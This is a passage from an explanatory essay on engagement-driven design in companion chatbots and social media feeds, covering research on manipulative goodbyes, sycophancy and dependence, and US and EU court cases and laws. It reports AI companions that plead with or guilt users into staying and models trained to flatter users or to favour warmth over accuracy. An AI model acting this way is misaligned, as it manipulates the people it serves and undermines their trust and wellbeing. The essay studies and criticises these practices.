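The hint worked best, and it relies on the same curiosity as a headline that leaves out the name of a town. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of the users said again that they were leaving. Many were being polite, and one offered to come back after eight that evening. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would include all of these replies.

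The study shows that these replies are common and keep people in the conversation, but it does not show that the apps learned them from training on engagement. A developer may have asked for a clingy character, or users may have written one. The underlying language model may also be imitating the novels and scripts in its training data, where lovers seldom part with a simple goodbye.

Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai's research company reported in 2023 that training a chatbot to keep users talking had lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes of the five apps, which counts against a simple link between this kind of training and manipulation. Chai's models may have changed by 2025, or they may have learned to keep users talking in some way that an audit of goodbyes would miss.

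### Whether people come to rely on chatbots

People may come to need chatbots, which is a more serious worry than spending an extra minute with one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested this. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and was told to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

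People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so these are only correlations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, lists two pre-registered questions, which concern the type of chatbot and the topic, the two things the researchers assigned at random.

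The results on those questions don't fit the worry very well. For the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice became less dependent than people with text. This comparison may make the voice look less harmful than it was, because the voice also led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4), and adjusting for time removes any harm from those extra minutes. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent.

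Most participants were never close to serious dependence. After the first week, they averaged 1.45 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5, and they used the chatbot for about five minutes a day. One person averaged nearly 28 minutes. Any harm probably falls mainly on such heavy users, and a trial of ordinary users includes too few of them to study. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people more or less lonely.

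### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. The company said it cared less about time and clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do, and it began to suggest breaks during long sessions. It had also changed how it used feedback after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone's well-being is engaging.

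Companies have commercial reasons not to manipulate their users. OpenAI argues that people who get real help will keep paying for a subscription. De Freitas and colleagues found that when an app replied manipulatively to a goodbye, people were more inclined to abandon it and criticise it to others, and that pleading or coercive replies had the strongest effect. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update within days, although test users had liked it.

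But OpenAI also says it tracks whether people return each day, week or month, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The sycophancy experiments give a reason to doubt this, because participants said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that flattered them. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and again promised not to optimise for time spent. It may keep that promise, but advertising would give it a reason to want longer conversations.

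A company may also lack a reason to give up short-term gains to keep users longer. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run anyway. If most users will leave an app within a few months, the company loses little by annoying them before then.

### Whether people simply prefer a warm assistant

Defenders can say critics mistake warmth for manipulation. A good nurse is warm, and patients are right to prefer her. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a cooler model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company soon restored the old one for paying customers. Some of them had found a patience in it they didn't get from anyone else, and it would be presumptuous to tell them all that they had been tricked.

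Warmth and honesty can compete in training, so a chatbot's tone is a poor guide to its honesty. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites an Oxford Internet Institute paper which found that training language models to be warm made them less reliable. A nurse can comfort a patient and still tell him that a lump needs a scan. A model that has learned warmth from users' approval may leave out the scan if users give higher ratings to answers that don't mention it.

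The preference itself is also weaker evidence than it seems. Someone can judge whether a chatbot was kind, but often can't judge whether it was right or know what it would have said to a less gullible person. For example, the user whose flight was never booked was satisfied until he got to the airport.

### How to detect learned manipulation in a live product

The most direct test is to train the same model twice, with and without the reward under suspicion, and give both versions the same conversations. If only the version trained on thumbs-up ratings tells the man that his brother is entirely to blame, it learned to do so from the ratings. OpenAI could have tested its explanation of the GPT-4o update this way. A companion app could stop rewarding anything that happens after a user says goodbye and retrain its model. If its characters then stop begging users to stay, the model had learned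 to beg from that reward. Otherwise, the developer should check the characters' instructions and the text the model learned from.

Detecting a chatbot that manipulates only a minority of its users takes more care. If it misbehaves with 2 per cent of users, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Testers should instead send the chatbot pairs of messages that differ only in signs of vulnerability, such as a mention that the user has nobody else to talk to, and compare the advice. Williams and colleagues warn that tests on unfamiliar prompts may miss behaviour a model has learned, so testers also need conversations like those it was trained on, which usually only the developer has.

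Under the definition that Kasirzadeh and Evans propose, a recommender exploits its influence over users if it would recommend something different in a world where recommendations couldn't change anyone. A company can't create that world, but it can approximate the test by training a second recommender that gets no credit for later clicks and comparing what the two show to the same people. If the original recommender, which does get credit for later clicks, keeps choosing items that few people click on, the company should check how those items affect the people who see them, because they could be something harmless, such as chess lessons.

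It would also have to check whether people become more predictable. zdgroff suggests giving one group a recommender and another group none, then putting both in the same environment and seeing whose choices are easier to predict. A large platform could keep a random group on a simpler feed for a year, then give everyone the same feed for a week. Easier prediction alone wouldn't prove manipulation, since people who have found what they like are predictable too. The company should also ask everyone at the start what they hope to see more of, and show them their answers a year later. Someone who now watches six hours of something she never asked for may be very happy with the change, or she may question how it happened.

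## How courts and regulators have drawn the line

Courts and regulators have to decide cases on the evidence they have, even before researchers agree on whether infinite scroll is addictive. The same feature can pass one legal test and fail another, because different laws set different tests. Some require proof that a product injured a particular person, while others depend on whether a design is likely to mislead people or whether a company took a risk seriously enough.

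### What the Los Angeles jury decided

On 25 March 2026 the jury in Kaley's case found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The decision was much narrower than a campaigner's claim, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), that the industry's "free rein to addict and harm children is over".

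Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A company can be negligent without wanting to hook anyone, so the executives' testimony about their good intentions couldn't settle the case. The test for causation is whether the negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, which California's standard jury instructions define as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to it. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause, so Kaley's turbulent home life didn't rule out a verdict in her favour.

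California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. Half of the $6 million was punitive damages, which punish the companies for how they behaved rather than compensate Kaley for what happened.

For most claims, a Californian civil jury only has to find the claim more likely true than not, and only nine of the twelve jurors have to agree. The verdict concerns one woman and doesn't bind the jury in the next case. The damages are a single sum, so they don't show how much autoplay, notifications or endless scrolling each contributed. As evidence about users in general, the verdict is weaker than a good randomised trial, although the jurors saw internal emails that few researchers have seen.

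The companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in early June (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). A judge can let a verdict stand because the evidence could support it, even if she would not have reached it herself. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app.

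The $6 million Kaley won is roughly 13 minutes of Meta's revenue, which averaged about $460,000 a minute in the second quarter of 2026. The verdict matters to the companies mainly because thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won as much as Kaley, the total would be $12 billion.

### How plaintiffs separate design from content

Section 230 generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The First Amendment also protects a company's own editorial choices. A girl who sues Instagram for showing her videos about dieting is likely to face both defences. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. ABC News reports that during the five-week trial the companies repeatedly objected to questions they thought were about content.

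This strategy draws heavily on *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 federal appeals court decision. Snapchat had a filter that let people display how fast they were travelling. Parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash argued that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. The court held that Section 230 didn't protect Snap, because the parents were challenging the design of Snap's own product, which Snap could have made safer without altering anything its users posted.

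Autoplay seems to pass the same test, but judges have disagreed even about the endless feed. In October 2023 Kuhl let negligence claims over the apps' design go ahead. But she rejected the argument that the apps were "products" subject to strict liability, under which the plaintiffs wouldn't have had to prove carelessness.

A month later Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of a parallel group of lawsuits, considered the features individually. She ruled that Section 230 blocked design claims about endless feeds, algorithms that promote engagement, companies' failure to set time limits for young users and the timing of notifications about other people's posts. She allowed claims about weak parental controls, obstacles to deleting an account and the lack of tools for users to limit their own time.

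A company that describes its feed as a neutral arrangement of other people's posts strengthens its claim to Section 230 protection but weakens its claim that the ranking is its own speech, and describing the feed as its own expression has the opposite effect. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother sue TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had copied a "blackout challenge" from a video that TikTok recommended. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover. Other appeals courts have treated recommendations as part of publishing users' posts, so a family's chances may depend on where it sues.

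### State laws against addictive feeds

In 2024, California and New York passed laws that avoid the problem of proving an injury by defining an "addictive feed". The definition is, roughly, a feed that uses information about a person or their device to select or rank users' posts for them. A platform needs a parent's consent to show a minor such a feed.

This definition is easy to apply, but it describes how a feed works rather than its effect on people, so nobody has to show that a child is addicted. A feed ranked by a boy's viewing history counts even if he looks at it for five minutes a day, whereas a chronological feed of the accounts he follows doesn't, even if it scrolls endlessly and he can't stop using it.

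In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court had already given companies some protection by saying that a platform that chooses posts according to its own standards is expressing itself. It left open whether this also applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. A company's claim to be expressing itself therefore gets weaker the more its feed is optimised to show people whatever they will click on.

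In September 2025 a federal appeals court relied on that distinction when NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, challenged California's law. The court refused to block the restriction on feeds before it took effect, because whether a given feed expresses anything depends on how it works. It did block a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because that rule restricted information based on its content.

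Even a neutral rule about interface features can fail in court because of which companies it covers. Utah passed a law that turned off autoplay, endless scrolling and push notifications for minors, but a federal judge temporarily blocked it in September 2024. The law covered only services on which people interact socially, and the judge considered this a distinction based on content.

### What the states claimed, and what Meta agreed to

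New Mexico sued Meta under its consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act, which bans deceptive and "unconscionable" trade practices. Unconscionable practices include taking advantage of someone's lack of knowledge or experience to a grossly unfair degree, which is close to what philosophers call exploiting a weakness. Unlike Kaley's lawyers, the state didn't have to trace one teenager's depression to one app. One day before the verdict in Kaley's case, a jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal.

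According to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026), a New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay a much larger penalty, $25 billion, in October 2026, after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about their privacy and its handling of hate speech. That penalty has little to do with addictive design. Meta said it would appeal this penalty too.

PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. Claims Journal reports settlements of up to $18 billion with nearly every state and US territory, and says Meta agreed to change how both apps work for teenagers.

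A company can have good reasons to settle a lawsuit even if it expects to win. If it sees a 30 per cent chance of losing $6 million at trial and expects to spend $2 million on lawyers, the trial would cost it $3.8 million on average, so it would save money by settling for $3 million. Settling also avoids the risk that a verdict will encourage other plaintiffs. Meta's payment therefore shows what it thought the lawsuits might cost, but is only weak evidence about whether Instagram makes teenagers ill.

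Settlements can still do more than verdicts to change a product. The Los Angeles jury awarded Kaley money, but its verdict did not require Instagram to change. In their settlement, the states obtained a promise of changes for every teenager they represent, along with a larger payment, equal to about 25 days of Meta's revenue.

### Test cases that ended before a verdict

Courts with thousands of similar lawsuits often try a few first, so that both sides can see how juries respond. Kaley's was the first test case in Los Angeles. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen settled with all the companies.

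Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began on 28 October 2026. The plaintiffs were S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. They said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and the other defendants' apps at about nine, and blamed features including autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with S.J. a few days before the trial and with K.D.B. on the trial's third day, which left Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant.

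Snap then settled with both teenagers on 2 November, as Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports. The lawyers were still choosing the jury, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*, so nobody decided whether autoplay had contributed to the teenagers' depression or eating disorders. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* describes Snap as joining Alphabet (YouTube's parent company), Meta and TikTok in resolving the allegations. All four companies did so by paying.

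These settlements also make the verdicts harder to interpret. If companies tend to settle the cases they are most likely to lose, juries will see weaker claims and may find for the companies more often. The opposite may happen if plaintiffs tend to drop weak claims. In both cases, a count of wins and losses is a poor guide to how many users the apps have harmed.

### A duty to manage risk in the European Union

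Articles 34 and 35 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) require the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The articles don't mention addictive design, but the DSA Observatory points to Recital 83, an explanatory passage in the law, which says that such risks can come from interface design that "may stimulate behavioural addictions".

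Regulators use this approach in other industries. A factory inspector can penalise a firm for leaving a saw unguarded even if it has injured no one. The inspector has to show that the danger was real and that the firm did too little about it, which is much easier than proving what caused a particular injury.

The European Commission applied this test to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and recommender system in a preliminary finding announced on 6 February 2026. According to Verfassungsblog, the Commission alleged that TikTok had not adequately assessed and reduced the risks from these features. It considered TikTok's existing screen-time limits insufficient and suggested that the company change the basic design of its app.

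A preliminary finding is closer to a detailed accusation than to a conviction. The company can respond, and the Commission can't impose a fine until it makes a final decision, which the company can then challenge in court. Cecilia Isola, a legal researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, expected an exchange of arguments, and earlier cases had taken a year or more. In late September, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) still described the TikTok finding as preliminary. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6 per cent of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion based on the $186 billion that ByteDance reportedly hoped to earn in 2025.

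Meta faces similar proceedings. In April 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that the company had done too little about children under 13 using Facebook and Instagram, and in July it turned to the apps' design. That month Agence France-Presse's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026) listed the same four kinds of feature as in the TikTok case.

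Article 28 of the DSA separately requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on it recommend, among other things, turning off by default any features that can contribute to excessive use. The guidelines are not binding, so a company can argue that it has protected children in some other way.

### How the KIDS Act defines addictive design

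The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would make some of that advice binding. Article 9, as Galissaire summarises it, would bar social media and video-sharing platforms from using designs that are "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors". The examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull children back to the app, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and features that threaten children with losing something if they don't return. A streak that resets to zero after a missed day would probably count as the last of these.

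The words "intended or likely" mean that a regulator doesn't have to settle whether a company intended the effects of a feature that won an A/B test, as long as the feature was likely to have them. A company that tried to hook children and failed would also break the rule, because intention alone is enough.

"Excessive" is harder to apply. ITIF objects that the word could cover books and television. That objection has some force if a regulator only counts hours, but less if it looks for children who lose sleep, neglect schoolwork or try to stop and fail. A company could measure these things in a trial, and a regulator could ask to see the results.

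The proposal would also restrict accounts by age. Children under 13 generally couldn't have their own, although parents could let them use some video services made for younger children. Those aged 13 and 14 would need a limited account, supervised by a parent and capped at an hour a day, according to *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026). From 15 they could open an account without permission, but the design rules would still protect them until 18.

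These design rules apply unless the company has established that the user is an adult, so it can either check ages or give everyone the safer version. Campaigners who dislike age checks may prefer giving everyone the safer version, which would also protect adults. But a company that earns more from the ordinary version has a good reason to check ages.

### A ban on manipulation and an off switch for addiction

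The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would protect adults as well as children and treats manipulation much more strictly than addictive design. It would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, which dates from 2005. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) quotes Article 10, which would ban interfaces designed "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. Article 10 would apply to every business with an online interface, whereas similar wording in the DSA applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law covers.

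A new blacklist would also ban ten practices in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. A red badge for a message that doesn't exist would be illegal without anyone having to settle what counts as manipulation. The Commission could add to the list without a new law, so companies would have less time to profit from a substitute for a banned practice.

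Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI as features that can encourage "compulsive or excessive use". The KIDS Act bans designs for minors on the same basis. For adults, the Digital Fairness Act would mostly require companies to let users turn such features off.

This difference makes sense if the worry is that a ban would be paternalistic. But the switch is set by default to what the company prefers. Suppose 60 of 100 users don't want autoplay, but only 15 of them find the setting to turn it off. The other 45 keep a feature they don't want. If autoplay were off by default, the 40 who like it could turn it on, and they would have a reason to look for the setting.

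The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group EDRi, finds this hard to accept. She notes that in the Commission's own consultation, 58 per cent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted users to opt in. That figure is weak evidence of what most users want, because it leaves out respondents who opposed any action and because people who answer consultations aren't typical of the public. Her comparison with cookie banners is more persuasive. Companies turned a right to refuse tracking into tiresome pop-ups, and many people came to blame the law.

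Article 29 might prevent some of this. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the proposal's main provisions as an outright ban on conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A company that put the off switch five menus deep would risk breaking this ban. One that asked users every morning whether they were sure they wanted autoplay off might also violate the blacklist.

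### Whether an off switch excuses the company

A feature could be both addictive under Article 17 and manipulative under Article 10. The text leaves it unclear whether providing a switch to turn the feature on or off is a defence to a charge of manipulation, and a good deal of money may depend on the answer. Domínguez de Olazábal wants lawmakers to make clear that it is not a defence.

Under the current consumer law directive, a practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to take a "transactional decision" they wouldn't otherwise have taken. This test suits misleading price tags but fits free apps badly, because someone who scrolls for another hour hasn't bought anything. Sibony and colleagues explain that Article 3(3) of the proposal would resolve this by stating that continuing to use a service counts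 as a transactional decision.

Under that rule, a regulator could bring a strong case against the streaming service whose five-second countdown is too short for tired older viewers to decide, so they watch an episode they would otherwise have skipped. It wouldn't matter that the retired teacher loved it, because the test concerns her decision. Ordinary infinite scroll is a harder case. An experiment could show that people stay longer with it than with pages, but the regulator would also have to show that it impairs their ability to decide, and the company would reply that users can stop whenever they like.

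The outcome may also depend on whose decision the regulator considers. Under consumer law, courts and regulators usually assess a practice by its effect on an average consumer, but they protect vulnerable groups by assessing its effect on those groups. The proposal would extend vulnerability to any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is less satisfied, because companies can also profit from ordinary exhaustion, loneliness or financial pressure. For example, being tired at midnight slightly impairs most people's judgement, but a court probably would not consider that grave.

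The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the whole proposal would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year, or about €30 for each person in the EU. That total covers subscription traps and many other practices as well as feeds. The estimate is notable mainly because it counts the value of lost time as a harm, so it can include users who are neither ill nor out of pocket.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and member state governments have yet to take positions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The rules would apply 12 months after the final version came into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements.

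### The AI Act's higher threshold

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

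The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) discusses this ban in relation to addictive design. The ban requires significant harm, which is a high threshold. A ranking system that leads someone to spend ten minutes in a way they regret is unlikely to meet it, even if this happens daily and to millions of people. A system that drew a depressed teenager into scrolling through the night for months might meet it. The Commission's guidelines on the ban include the example of a game that uses AI to give children unpredictable rewards so that they play compulsively.

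The table applies the European rules to cases discussed earlier. The entries are estimates, because no court has ruled on any of these cases and two of the laws are only proposals.

| Case | Digital Fairness Act: manipulative interfaces | Digital Fairness Act: addictive features | KIDS Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False "unread" badge shown to an adult | Banned | Not needed | Doesn't apply | Only with significant harm |
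| Countdown too quick for tired adults | Probably banned | Off switch | Doesn't apply | Very unlikely |
| Infinite scroll for an adult | Uncertain | Off switch | Doesn't apply | Very unlikely |
| Infinite scroll for a 15-year-old | Uncertain | Off switch | Banned unless there are meaningful breaks | Only with significant harm |
| Companion chatbot that begs an adult to stay | Quite possibly banned | Possibly an off switch | Doesn't apply | Only with significant harm |

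The false badge is the easiest case for lawyers, as it was for philosophers. Infinite scroll is legal for adults under all these laws unless a regulator can show that it manipulates them or, under the DSA, that a very large platform has neglected its risks.

### Laws on companion chatbots

A chatbot that pleads with its user raises a different legal problem from a feed because no other user wrote the words. That makes Section 230 a doubtful defence for what a company's chatbot says. The First Amendment may not protect the company either. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the company behind Character.AI over her son's suicide, and said she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage.

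New York and California have passed laws about AI companions. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. New York requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human. In California, a company that knows a user is a minor must remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours.

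These laws mostly address deception and emergencies, and do not regulate engagement. An earlier draft of California's law would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion apps from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The version they passed allows an app that has disclosed it is software to ask a user not to leave.

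The European KIDS Act would go further for children. Stanciuc reports that it would switch off AI chatbots for minors. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) reports that it would bar companions that minors can still access from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The rule also covers general chatbots, so it could apply to a homework helper that starts to behave like a friend.

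Roeingh asks how a company could test for a dependency that may take months to develop. It could randomly assign adults to a warmer or cooler version of the companion for six months, then compare how much trouble each group had going without it for a week. But adults may react differently from a lonely 13-year-old, and few parents would volunteer their child for the warmer version. Regulators will probably have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the companion objects when a child says goodnight. These are much easier to check, since a tester can say goodnight to it 200 times and record how it responds.
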